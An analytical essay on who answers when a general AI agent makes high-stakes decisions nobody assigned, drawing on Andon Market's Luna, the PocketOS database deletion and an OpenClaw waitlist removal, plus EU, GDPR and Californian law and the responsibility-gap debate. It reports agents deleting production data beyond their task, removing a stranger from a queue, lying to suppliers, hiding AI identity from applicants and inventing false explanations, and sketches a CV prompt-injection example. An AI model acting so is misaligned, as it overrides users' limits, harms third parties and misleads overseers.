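# Who is responsible when a general AI agent makes a high-stakes decision nobody assigned to it

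## How an agent comes to make a decision nobody assigned to it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal, working through tools such as email, a web browser or a booking system. Some companies sell agents for one named job, but a general agent's maker offers it for a wide range of tasks, so the user supplies the goal and the agent works out the steps. Along the way, the agent may make decisions that matter a good deal to other people, such as whether a job applicant gets an answer or which patient a clinic sees first. A decision is high-stakes if it materially affects someone's access to work, credit, services, care or similar goods, though statutes set different thresholds. It is unassigned if nobody asked or designated the agent to make it.

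Lawyers and philosophers dispute who should answer for an unassigned decision, partly because much AI regulation depends on the purpose a provider declares for its system. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on systems intended for uses such as recruitment, but providers don't sell inbox assistants for that purpose. Other laws apply whatever the declared purpose, but they hold someone responsible for making the decision, giving authority, or failing to foresee the harm. When nobody assigned the decision, any of these people can be hard to identify. How hard depends on the mechanism that produced the decision.

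### From a broad goal to a decision about a person

An agent runs in a loop. The software around the model sends it a text containing the goal, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output names the next action, such as searching the mailbox for unread messages. The software carries out that action, adds the result to the record and sends the whole text back, repeating this until the model's output marks the task as finished or someone stops the run. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, who founded the AI-testing company Andon Labs, describe their own set-up similarly in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, as a running loop with some tools, their descriptions and little else.

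An agent's top-level goal can be very short. Willison (2025), in *Project Vend*, quoted the instructions that Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic gave to an agent running a vending machine in Anthropic's office. They included "Your task is to generate profits from it" and some advice about wholesalers and order sizes. The agent's tools included web search, a notebook and a way to talk to people. The quoted passage doesn't cover which customers deserve a discount. When customers asked for discounts, the agent decided person by person who got one. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it handed out numerous discount codes and gave some goods away.

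In older software, someone has to write a rule before the program can reject an applicant, such as "if the applicant has no degree, reject." A colleague or a court can find that rule in the code and ask who put it there. An agent can decide to leave an applicant unanswered without any such rule. The only record of that decision may be one action among several hundred in a log, which the person who set the goal may never open.

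One obvious way to limit unassigned decisions is to have the agent ask before it acts, but people tire of constant questions and turn them off. On The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Welcome to AI in the AM*, the Andon Labs founders said they had told their shop-running agent not to seek confirmation all the time. It sometimes did so anyway, which they attributed to its training as a chat assistant. They also said that in their simulated businesses, Anthropic's models, told only to make money, lied to suppliers about rival quotes. One model got a competitor to depend on it for stock and then dictated that competitor's prices. Nobody lost anything, since the competitor was another agent in a simulation, but the models took these steps to make a profit without anyone having specified them.

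### The parties

Up to five parties stand around a decision of this kind:

- The model developer trains the underlying AI model.
- The provider puts the agent on the market, or into service, under its own name. Sometimes this is the same company as the model developer.
- The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority.
- The user is the individual who gives the agent its instructions.
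- The affected person is the applicant, customer or patient about whom the agent decides.

A clinic might use an agent to manage its calendar. An AI laboratory trained the model, a software firm sells the agent, the clinic deploys it, a receptionist types in the goal, and the result affects how long a patient waits. The laboratory has probably never heard of the clinic, and the receptionist has probably never read the software firm's technical documents. Each of them knows something that would help prevent a bad decision, but they normally have no occasion to share it.

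### Three invented examples

A manager tells an AI office assistant to keep her inbox under control. It archives newsletters, drafts replies and moves invoices to the accounts folder. Then her firm advertises a vacancy, and two hundred people write to her directly. The agent answers the messages that resemble ones it has answered before and files the others as low priority. Some applicants never hear back. The agent has screened the candidates, though the manager did not ask it to and does not know that it did.

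An online retailer tells a support agent to cut refund abuse. The agent reads order histories and finds accounts with many refunds. At first it asks those customers for photographs of the damage. Later it refuses their refunds, and after a few weeks it refuses to serve them at all, including a man who had received three faulty kettles.

Suppose a clinic's calendar agent has the goal of filling slots efficiently. When a patient cancels, the agent must offer the slot to somebody else at short notice. It reads patients' stated reasons for their visits and starts making the first offer to whoever's wording sounds most urgent. "Chest tightness" goes ahead of "a bit tired", and a patient who plays down her symptoms goes to the back. The agent is now doing triage, the ordering of patients by medical urgency, which clinics normally leave to trained staff.

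### Requested, implied and unprompted decisions

A decision is requested if a person asked for it. If the retailer had written "close the accounts of customers who abuse refunds", the closures would count as requested, even if the agent judged the kettles badly.

A decision is implied if nobody asked for it but the agent cannot sensibly reach its goal without making decisions of that kind. One way to check is to ask whether a competent new employee with the same goal and tools could do the job without ever making such a decision. If she could, the decision is not implied, and if nobody requested it either, it is unprompted.

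The check gives a mixed result for each of the three examples. The calendar agent cannot fill an empty slot without choosing a patient, so its goal implies some choice among patients. But nothing in the goal calls for judging urgency from a text box, since a new receptionist could ring the people who had waited longest. The support agent's goal plainly implies refusing some refunds, since there is no other way to cut abuse, but cutting a customer off altogether goes further than the goal requires. A retailer might reasonably reply that any shop blocks repeat offenders. The inbox is the hardest to classify. Deciding what the manager sees first is implied, but leaving applicants without any answer may not be, because a polite holding reply to all two hundred would have kept the inbox just as tidy. In each case the goal required sorting people in some way, and the agent chose a criterion or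 a level of severity that the goal had left open.

Drift is the movement of an agent from its assigned task into an unassigned decision, without an attacker or a request leading it there. Drift is mild when the decision was implied, and whoever set the goal could easily have foreseen it. It is much less clear that they could have foreseen an unprompted decision. The degree of drift also depends on how broadly someone phrased the goal. For example, "run the company" implies nearly every decision about job applicants, while "archive the newsletters" implies almost none.

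The same silence towards applicants could come about without any drift. Suppose the manager dislikes older candidates and tells the assistant to discard their emails. That is misuse, because a person is deliberately using the agent to do wrong. Or suppose an applicant hides white text in his CV that instructs any AI reading it to discard the rival applications. That is hijacking, because an attacker chose the outcome, and security researchers call the technique prompt injection. The change can also happen gradually. The manager asks the assistant to flag messages from applicants, a month later to summarise their CVs, and by spring to forward only the best ten. Nobody decided to introduce a screening tool, but a person requested each step and the agent stayed on its task throughout.

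Real incidents often involve someone trying to manipulate the agent. The vending-machine agent gave its discounts because Anthropic's staff talked it into them. People in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom quickly manipulated a similar agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Such attempts can also fail. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a Fortune editor who forged a letter on hotel letterhead to make a request to a purchasing agent look official, but the agent rejected it. Unlike drift, each of these cases involves a person who wanted the result, whether or not they got it.

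### Andon Market

The best-documented case of an agent taking on decisions about people's jobs is Luna, which Andon Labs chose to manage a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and opened the shop, Andon Market, in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna was given $100,000, a corporate card, internet access, and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic is the model developer. Andon Labs is both provider and deployer, and its staff are the users because they give Luna its instructions.

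The two accounts of Luna's instruction differ a little, but neither mentions staff. The company's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, said Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space. When an interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution asked the founders whether they had told Luna to make money, they said they thought they had told it that it was running a store, and that for a model this is close to making a profit.

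Luna hired staff anyway. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and, as The Next Web reports, offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It hired two full-time workers, according to Lichtenberg, though Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026) counts three hires by August, one of them part-time. The launch post explains that Luna hired people "because Luna knew that she needed them". Whether or not Luna literally knew this, its goal implied hiring, because somebody had to put the candles on the shelf.

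The founders very probably expected Luna to hire staff, at least by the time the offers went out, though they have not said so outright in their interviews. They told The Cognitive Revolution that Luna's choice of stock had surprised them, but expressed no such surprise about the staff. Andon Labs also formally employs the workers, on guaranteed pay, which it could hardly do without knowing about them. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* lists hiring among the things Luna is designed to manage. This is at most a very mild case of drift, because Andon Labs came close to designating Luna as its recruiter when it handed over the shop, told the agent to stop asking, and then took the recruits onto its own payroll.

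Luna's choices while hiring are more concerning. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, saying they lacked retail experience. A human shopkeeper might well do the same. Luna also did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, explaining that leading with this in a job listing would "likely deter good applicants". Recruiting implied some criterion for rejecting people, though not that particular one, and it did not imply concealing that the recruiter was an AI. According to The Next Web, everything beyond the lease, the money and the instruction came from the agent.

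Luna became better known for a dismissal, but in that case Andon Labs requested the assessment and humans made the final decision. One worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before and lost track of it. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and told it to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. MENA Startup Digest reports that Luna at first suggested a formal warning and recommended termination only after further guidance. "Luna needed a nudge from us", the company wrote in the account that Pirate Wires quotes. Humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

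The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, includes a machine-written summary saying that the AI fired the worker for repeated lateness, although the dismissal followed a human prompt. A reader who counted cases from such summaries would overestimate how often AI agents act autonomously. The Next Web goes to the opposite extreme, concluding that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt. This is true of the dismissal, but it is true of the hiring only if "open a store" counts as a prompt to reject a particular computer science student.

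At least one of Luna's acts, closing the shop at weekends, was entirely unprompted. When someone asked why, Luna answered that the closure gave the team a break. Backlund explained on Latent Space that Luna had scheduled staff for those weekends, but then stopped using its scheduling tool, tried to keep track in its own text files and made a mess of them. Luna came up with the reason about a break afterwards. The closures didn't threaten anyone's livelihood, since the workers have guaranteed pay, but the episode is a reason not to treat an agent's explanation of a decision as evidence of how the decision arose.

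### Acts that nobody prompted

An agent can go far beyond its task without deciding anything about a person. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy kept apart from the live system. When it ran into an obstacle, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, that held the live database and its backups. In an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" and that the deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a thirty-hour outage. Railway later helped to recover the data.

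Crane's firm deployed the agent, so he had some interest in attributing the initiative to it. The incident database also notes that the agent used an access token with very broad permissions, which someone must have issued. Even so, nobody requested the deletion and the task did not imply it. The deletion harmed PocketOS and the rental firms that depend on it, but there was no affected person in the relevant sense, because the agent did not assess any customer and decide against them. The question of who pays for a broken database is older and easier than that of who answers for a rejected applicant.

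The case closest to an agent drifting unprompted into a decision about a person happened at a gym in Australia. A man named Andrew had set OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to book fitness classes for him. According to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild*, Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked the agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent replied that it had removed the person in first place while testing what it could do. The booking system did not check who was cancelling whose reservation. A notice about the case from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, adds that the agent could not reverse the removal (ASD, 2026).

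How to judge the removal depends on what Andrew said. If he only asked whether a move was possible, the agent should have answered yes or no, and the removal was unprompted. But Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up. That request implied some disadvantage to the people ahead of him, though losing a place in the queue is much milder than being removed from it. ASD's wording, that the agent achieved the requested task in a way the user had not explicitly approved, fits the Axios account better. Either way, the stranger lost only a spot in the queue for a fitness class. If an agent removed someone from a hospital's waiting list by the same mechanism, that would be a high-stakes decision.

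None of these incidents is a high-stakes decision about a person that an agent made wholly unprompted, and documented cases of that kind are very scarce. Some of the scarcity may be real, and tests of how often agents leave their task provide some independent evidence about that. Some of it surely arises because a case becomes public only if someone notices it. PocketOS noticed because its database was gone, and Andrew found out because his agent told him. An applicant who gets no reply to an email usually assumes that the firm was not interested, and so has little reason to suspect that an agent made the decision.

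## What counts as a high-stakes decision, and when an agent has made one

An applicant who never hears back may have a complaint against someone. That depends partly on whether the law treats the matter as high-stakes, and partly on whether the agent made the decision or a person made it with the agent's help. Lawmakers in the EU and California have set rules on both questions, but the rules differ.

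### Which matters are high-stakes

In the EU's AI Act, legislators used a list. Annex III names eight areas and, within each, the uses of AI that count as high-risk. The list is closed, so a use that doesn't appear on it isn't high-risk by this route, however much harm it does. Four entries matter most here:

- Employment: recruiting and selecting people, and decisions about workers' terms, promotion, dismissal, tasks or performance.
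- Public benefits and services, including healthcare: judging who is eligible, or granting, reducing or revoking the benefit, by or on behalf of a public authority.
- Credit: evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except to detect financial fraud.
- Emergencies: classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for dispatch, and triage of emergency patients.

Each entry covers a system only if its provider intends it for that use. If we assume for now that the provider does, only the subject matter and the agent's role are in doubt.

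The inbox assistant is then the easy example, since the list names filtering job applications. It doesn't include what the retailer's support agent does. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count housing, electricity and telecommunications among essential private services, but Annex III covers access to private services only where AI assesses credit or handles life and health insurance. Banning a man from a shop over three faulty kettles involves neither. The table of agent types in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists a customer-service agent as high-risk only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions.

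The clinic is harder to classify. The European Commission excludes appointment scheduling from the emergency entry because it "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies", but includes the ordering of patients in an emergency department. The calendar agent began by scheduling appointments and now moves patients with "chest tightness" up the list. In an ordinary clinic, that probably isn't emergency triage. But if the clinic works on behalf of a public authority, the entry on public services may apply, since the draft treats software that sets priorities for home care as high-risk. Triage software that qualifies as a medical device can also come under the Act by another route.

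California's list is shorter. Wilson's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025) describes a "significant decision" as one that results in the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. The law firm Fisher Phillips says financial services include instalment plans, so the retailer's agent would make a significant decision by refusing the man credit for a fourth kettle, but not by refusing to sell him the kettle. Because the definition covers only provision or denial, it doesn't cover a decision that delays a patient's care by a week.

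Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that produce legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. This general test is vaguer than a list, which the GDPR doesn't have, but it covers more. Buyers have legal rights over faulty goods, so refusing the man his refund arguably has a legal effect. Although the ban sounds worse, the refusal would then be the stronger case under Article 22.

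Hiring counts as high-stakes under all three laws, so it is the best example for considering the harder question of when an agent has made a decision.

### The AI Act: the system's task

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database.

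Profiling rules out the exemption. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting which applicant will do the job well is profiling, but grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily. The exemption therefore rarely covers agents that choose between people, because most ways of choosing involve some prediction about them.

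The European Commission says a provider can't keep its system out of the high-risk category by requiring a person to sign off. Classification depends on what the system is for, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The human role matters only as evidence, so if a clerk does the real assessment, that helps to show that the system's task was preparatory.

All this could still change, because the guidelines are a May 2026 draft, they won't be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission invited comments until 23 June, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The general part of the draft also gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the Annex III duties, instead of 2 August 2026.

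The test is limited in a more basic way because a provider applies it before the system goes on the market. It sorts software by task and cannot be used to identify when an agent rejected somebody.

### The GDPR: how heavily people rely on the output

Article 22 of the GDPR does apply to individual decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data,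 such as the health information the clinic's agent regularly reads.

An unassigned decision will rarely meet these conditions. The manager with two hundred applications might argue that she needed automated screening to hire anyone. But she can't offer applicants a way to contest a decision she doesn't know about.

The word "solely" seems to let a bank buy a credit score, have an employee click "refuse", and maintain that a human made the decision. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a poor score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the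 lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

One of the court's reasons was that the woman would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency would have owed her no explanation because it wouldn't have counted as making a decision. The manager's firm both runs the agent and employs the person who relies on it, so an applicant knows whom to ask, if she suspects there is something to ask about. The court's broad reading of "decision" should still apply, because a score affects an applicant in the same way whoever calculates it, although the judgment concerned two separate companies.

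The court also didn't define "strongly". Refusal in almost every case clearly meets that standard. A manager who reads the files and then sides with the agent eight times in ten is much harder to classify, since she may simply agree with it.

### California: what the human reviewer did

California's rules apply to automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Under the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, ADMT is technology that processes personal information and wholly or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

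The California Privacy Protection Agency had first proposed a wider rule. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decision-making, meaning that the output was a key factor in the decision. The agency dropped this provision, which is close to the SCHUFA test. Some commenters objected that people over-rely on automated systems, and that businesses would escape the rules by adding a token human, as they said businesses had done under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. In *FSOR Appendix B*, a collection of its replies to comments, the agency answered that a reviewer has to devote the necessary time and resources to the analysis. This addresses the employee who clicks without reading, but not the one who reads carefully and still defers to the machine, which was a large part of the commenters' concern.

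The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but the duties on businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions begin on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The employment-law firm Littler notes that the regulations generally apply only to mid-sized and large for-profit employers. A covered business must assess the risks, notify people before it uses the technology, let them opt out, and give them access to information about how it used the technology on them. Some businesses don't have to offer the opt-out, notably those that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A business can't give advance notice when an agent starts screening applicants without being assigned to, because the business doesn't know it is using ADMT.

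### Five hard cases

Take the manager's inbox again, and vary what the agent does with the two hundred applications.

Sorting the applications may be harmless. The European Commission treats filing documents into fixed folders as a narrow procedural task, but not ranking them or labelling them "useful" and "less useful", because that involves a value judgement. An agent that sorts applications by date is therefore exempt, but one that sorts them by how promising they look is not, even if the manager reads all two hundred. Under the other two laws, how far down she reads matters. If she stops after the twentieth, nobody has considered the remaining 180 people, so the agent's ordering has decided the outcome for them. Commenters in California asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to exclude the search software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. The agency refused,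 replying that the rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement.

A summary has a better claim to exemption because it contains no verdict. The European Commission gives the example of software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. It exempts the software because the official must still review the relevant information in the reports. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that human involvement has no effect, and people may ask for summaries precisely to avoid reading the originals. An agent that leaves out the line explaining a two-year gap in a CV may have ended the application. Yet a manager who reads the summary and rejects the applicant appears to have made a human decision under Article 22. A court could extend SCHUFA to a summary that she relies on entirely, but a summary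 is further from a decision than a score is. Her position might be weaker in California, where a reviewer must also look at other relevant information, although the agency says she need not look at all of it.

The laws differ most in how they treat recommendations. In the European Commission's view, a system that produces a specific recommendation "plays a decisive role" and so can't be preparatory, whether or not anyone follows the recommendation. Under SCHUFA, the outcome depends on whether the manager relies on it. In California, the rules don't cover the tool if a competent person reviews its recommendations, even if she follows every one.

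At Andon Market, the agent Luna recommended a dismissal that each law would treat differently, leaving aside where and when each one applies. Recommending dismissals is high-risk work under the AI Act. California's rules would probably not cover the dismissal, because people with authority to reject it had looked at it. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers it would depend on how heavily the staff relied on Luna. They had nudged Luna from a warning towards termination, so they seem to have influenced it more than it influenced them.

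Splitting the work between several agents does not necessarily keep each one exempt. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from the CVs, another compares them with the advertisement, and a third invites everyone with eight matches out of ten. Extraction alone would be procedural, but the European Commission treats linked agents as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision, and the parts then lose their separate exemptions. Wesley Horion, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, thinks this prevents attempts to split a system artificially.

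It probably does for a firm that builds the whole chain on purpose. But the draft limits the principle to linked actions that together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". If the manager's firm connects three agents from three providers, perhaps nobody intended such a purpose. Under the other two laws, if no person intervenes anywhere in the chain, the outcome is fully automated, whichever agent took the decisive step. If the manager reviews the final list of invitations, her review counts. A colleague's check halfway through doesn't count if it covered only the extracted data, because the colleague hasn't reviewed the choice.

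The table assumes that the provider intended the system for recruitment, since otherwise the AI Act column would be empty.

| What the agent does | AI Act: high-risk? | GDPR Article 22: automated decision? | California: ADMT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the applications | No, if into fixed folders. Yes, if ranked by merit | Yes for those the manager never reaches because she trusts the order | Yes for those nobody reviews |
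| Summarises each CV | No, if staff must still check the originals | Probably not | Not if the reviewer also considers other relevant information |
| Recommends whom to hire | Yes | Yes, if the manager draws strongly on it | Not if a competent reviewer analyses it |
| Leaves a message unanswered | Yes, if the silence follows from an evaluation | Probably | Probably, but "uses" is open to dispute |
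| Does one small step in a chain | Yes, if the chain as a whole influences the decision | Yes without a human. With one, it depends on reliance | Yes, unless someone properly reviews the result |

### Whether an omission can be a decision

It is harder to show that leaving a message unanswered is a decision, because legislators mostly had acts in mind. The European Commission's draft comes closest to addressing this. It defines a decision in employment as "any act or omission attributable to the employer" that materially affects the worker's position, and a footnote gives failure to promote as an example. That definition concerns people who already have the job. For applicants, the draft has a similar effect because it treats any analysis that influences access to later stages of recruitment as filtering. If an agent files an application as low priority and nobody then opens it, the agent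 has filtered it. The draft exempts sending every applicant the same acknowledgement, which is not filtering.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the judges in SCHUFA read the word broadly, and the recitals mention the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention. Silence also meets the "solely" condition more easily than the other four cases do, since no person took part. If an agent's rejection email would count as a decision, the same rejection without an email probably should too.

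In California the firm has a better defence. The duties fall on a business that "uses" automated decision-making technology to make a significant decision, and the manager might say that nobody can use a tool to make a decision they don't know about. When one commenter raised agentic AI that automates routine business functions, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the rules apply to the extent that a business is using it to make a significant decision. That doesn't settle whether a business can do so unknowingly. On the manager's reading, oddly, a firm would have fewer duties the less it knew about its own software. The rules also leave out spam filters and simple tools for organising data, but National Law Review notes that this exclusion doesn't apply when they replace human judgement, as the agent did here.

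Not every silence is a decision, though. If the mail server fails and loses all two hundred messages, the applicants suffer the same harm, but the agent hasn't chosen between them. A workable test is whether a different application, sent at the same moment, would have got an answer. If adding a line about retail experience would have produced a reply, the agent was distinguishing between applicants, and its silence was a rejection. If instead the agent answered messages in order of arrival and hit its spending limit after forty, the forty-first applicant could have got a reply only by writing sooner. The agent's silence is then closer to a breakdown than to a judgement about her, even if she can't tell the difference.

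Under this test, a clinic's agent that drops messages at random hasn't made a decision, although being ignored at random is no better for a patient with chest tightness. Her complaint would be that the clinic didn't run a working inbox, and negligence law can deal with that without finding a decision. The test also counts some ordinary software as making decisions. A spam filter that discards an application because it contains the word "free" has distinguished between applicants. That seems right, and the Californian exclusion for spam filters stops at about the same point. The greater difficulty is practical, because applying the test means running the application again with one detail changed, which the firm can do but the applicant can't.

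## The argument that nobody is responsible

Suppose the inbox assistant has buried an application, and the firm concedes that this was a decision. The applicant wants someone to answer for it. The manager says she never asked for any screening, the provider says it sells an email tool, and the model developer says it has never heard of either of them. Blaming the software seems silly. This looks like an accountability gap, in which a harm seems to call for someone to answer for it but no one meets the conditions for doing so. Philosophers usually call this a responsibility gap, and they have argued for over twenty years about whether such gaps exist. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which has at least four meanings here.

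### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring the outcome about, even in a small way. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how ordinary people assign causal responsibility for harms involving AI, describes a "dense causal web" from which society has to select the contributions that matter. The manager is part of that web because she set the goal. So is the colleague who put her email address in the job advertisement, though nobody would blame him.

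A person deserves blame if she did something wrong and has no good excuse, even if she caused no harm. For example, the manager would be careless if she clicked past a warning on the set-up screen that the assistant tends to bury messages from strangers. This would be true even if the firm then cancelled the vacancy before anyone applied, so that no applicant was harmed.

The duty to explain and repair can exist without blame. Say the manager finds the folder in June, and nobody could have expected what the agent did. She is still the person who can open the files, tell the applicants what happened and reconsider them if the job is still vacant. They can reasonably expect this of her without thinking she did anything wrong. If she closes the folder again and keeps quiet, she deserves blame for that, but not for what the agent did.

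Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It doesn't require blame. Employers often have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, however carefully they supervised them. Conversely, ignoring an applicant is shabby but usually lawful, unless the firm discriminates. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Legislators can close such gaps, but they can't make a blameless person deserve blame. Software Architecture Gathering's *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026) notes that California has already barred deployers from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence against liability.

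### The gap argument

The argument for a gap is about blame, and it's short:

1. To deserve blame for a decision, one must have controlled it and known what was happening.
2. No human controlled or foresaw the agent's decision to leave the applicants unanswered.
3. The agent itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the decision.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

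Andreas Matthias gave the argument its modern form in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes over responsibility for using it. Matthias argued that neither can predict a learning machine's behaviour, even in principle, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap. He also extended the argument to legal liability, but that doesn't follow, because the law can make people pay without finding them at fault.

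Robert Sparrow used similar reasoning in *Killer Robots* (2007) to reach a different conclusion. He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime, and considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. The officer's order didn't determine what the weapon did. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it is pointless. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths. His argument doesn't excuse someone who has already deployed one.

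Matthias's case is weaker for today's agents because, unlike in his machines, the underlying model usually stays fixed between updates, though the agent may keep notes. A provider can therefore test the same model on ten thousand invented inboxes before selling it and check how it handles job applications. The provider may well learn that agents of this kind bury applications, though it won't learn what the agent will do in this manager's inbox.

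### Whether an agent can deserve blame

The premise that the agent is not responsible is the least disputed. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) say the word "autonomous" tempts people to deny it. Engineers use the word for a system that carries out steps without a prompt for each one, but Kant used it for the capacity to give oneself moral law, which no current AI system has. They argue that when a firm attributes a failure to the agent's autonomy, it draws attention away from the people who set the permissions and approved the deployment.

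A panel of AI experts that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group consulted in September 2026 mostly took the same side. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 55 per cent of the 29 respondents agreed and 17 per cent strongly agreed that responsible governance will fail if it "treats agents as autonomous decision makers", while 17 per cent disagreed or strongly disagreed and 10 per cent were neutral. One panellist, the chief executive Amit Shah, said the phrase "autonomous decision maker" allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary".

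Seventy-two per cent of 29 is 21 people, which is a small sample of the field. The statement is also about governance, and someone could reject it without thinking that software deserves blame. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University, who strongly disagreed, said only that governance doesn't necessarily fail when it treats agents this way. Still, it's hard to see what blaming the inbox assistant would achieve. It could apologise, but the apology might not reflect why it acted. Luna, the agent that ran the shop in San Francisco, later gave a kind reason for its weekend closures that turned out to be wrong.

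### Control, ignorance and roles

The claim that no human had control is much weaker. The manager didn't control where the two hundredth application went, but she connected the agent to her mailbox and let it archive messages. Releasing something unpredictable is itself an act that a person controls. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry field doesn't control where the sparks land, but we still blame him if the neighbour's barn catches fire. Medsker and Virmani go further and hold that a system's apparent decisions always come from objectives, constraints and permitted actions that people chose.

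That is true, but it doesn't show that the manager is to blame for what the agent did. Data & Society (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what someone asks an agent to do and what it does. The manager chose the goal, and the agent worked out the plan. Someone who thinks nobody is responsible can grant that she controlled the release and reply that she therefore deserves blame only for releasing it. If it was reasonable to give a popular email assistant access to an inbox, there is nothing to blame her for. The bonfire is different because everybody knows that bonfires throw sparks. So the dispute about control comes down to what she knew or should have known.

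Not knowing is often a poor excuse. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who harms a baby with a treatment he would have known was dangerous if he had read his medical journals. He meant well when he treated the baby, so any fault lies in his earlier failure to read. The manager's case has the same two stages. She had no reason to think about applicants when she set up the assistant in January. But when the firm published her address in a job advertisement in March, she knew that strangers would write to her about work and that an agent was sorting her mail, and she could have checked the low-priority folder in five minutes.

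She could have foreseen that an agent that sorts messages would sort job applications too. She didn't need to foresee which applicant would suffer, or by what criterion. The provider has even less excuse on this point. It can't predict when a particular customer will have a vacancy, but a company with fifty thousand customers can be certain that some of them are hiring.

But a duty to find out has limits. If the manager had to read several hundred actions in the log, there would be little point in having the agent answer the email. A sensible standard would weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake for other people. It could easily require five minutes of checking during a recruitment round, but a daily audit of newsletters would be absurd. Some ignorance would remain that no reasonable effort could have prevented, and the gap argument still works for those cases.

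People can also be responsible because of their roles. A newspaper's editor answers for an article she never read, because that is part of the job. When an agent makes a high-stakes decision nobody assigned to it, that decision was often already part of someone's job. In the inbox example, nobody took on the role of supervising an AI screening tool, since nobody knew there was one, but the manager had already taken on the job of choosing someone for the vacancy. A clinic also has the job of deciding which patients need care first, whatever its calendar software does.

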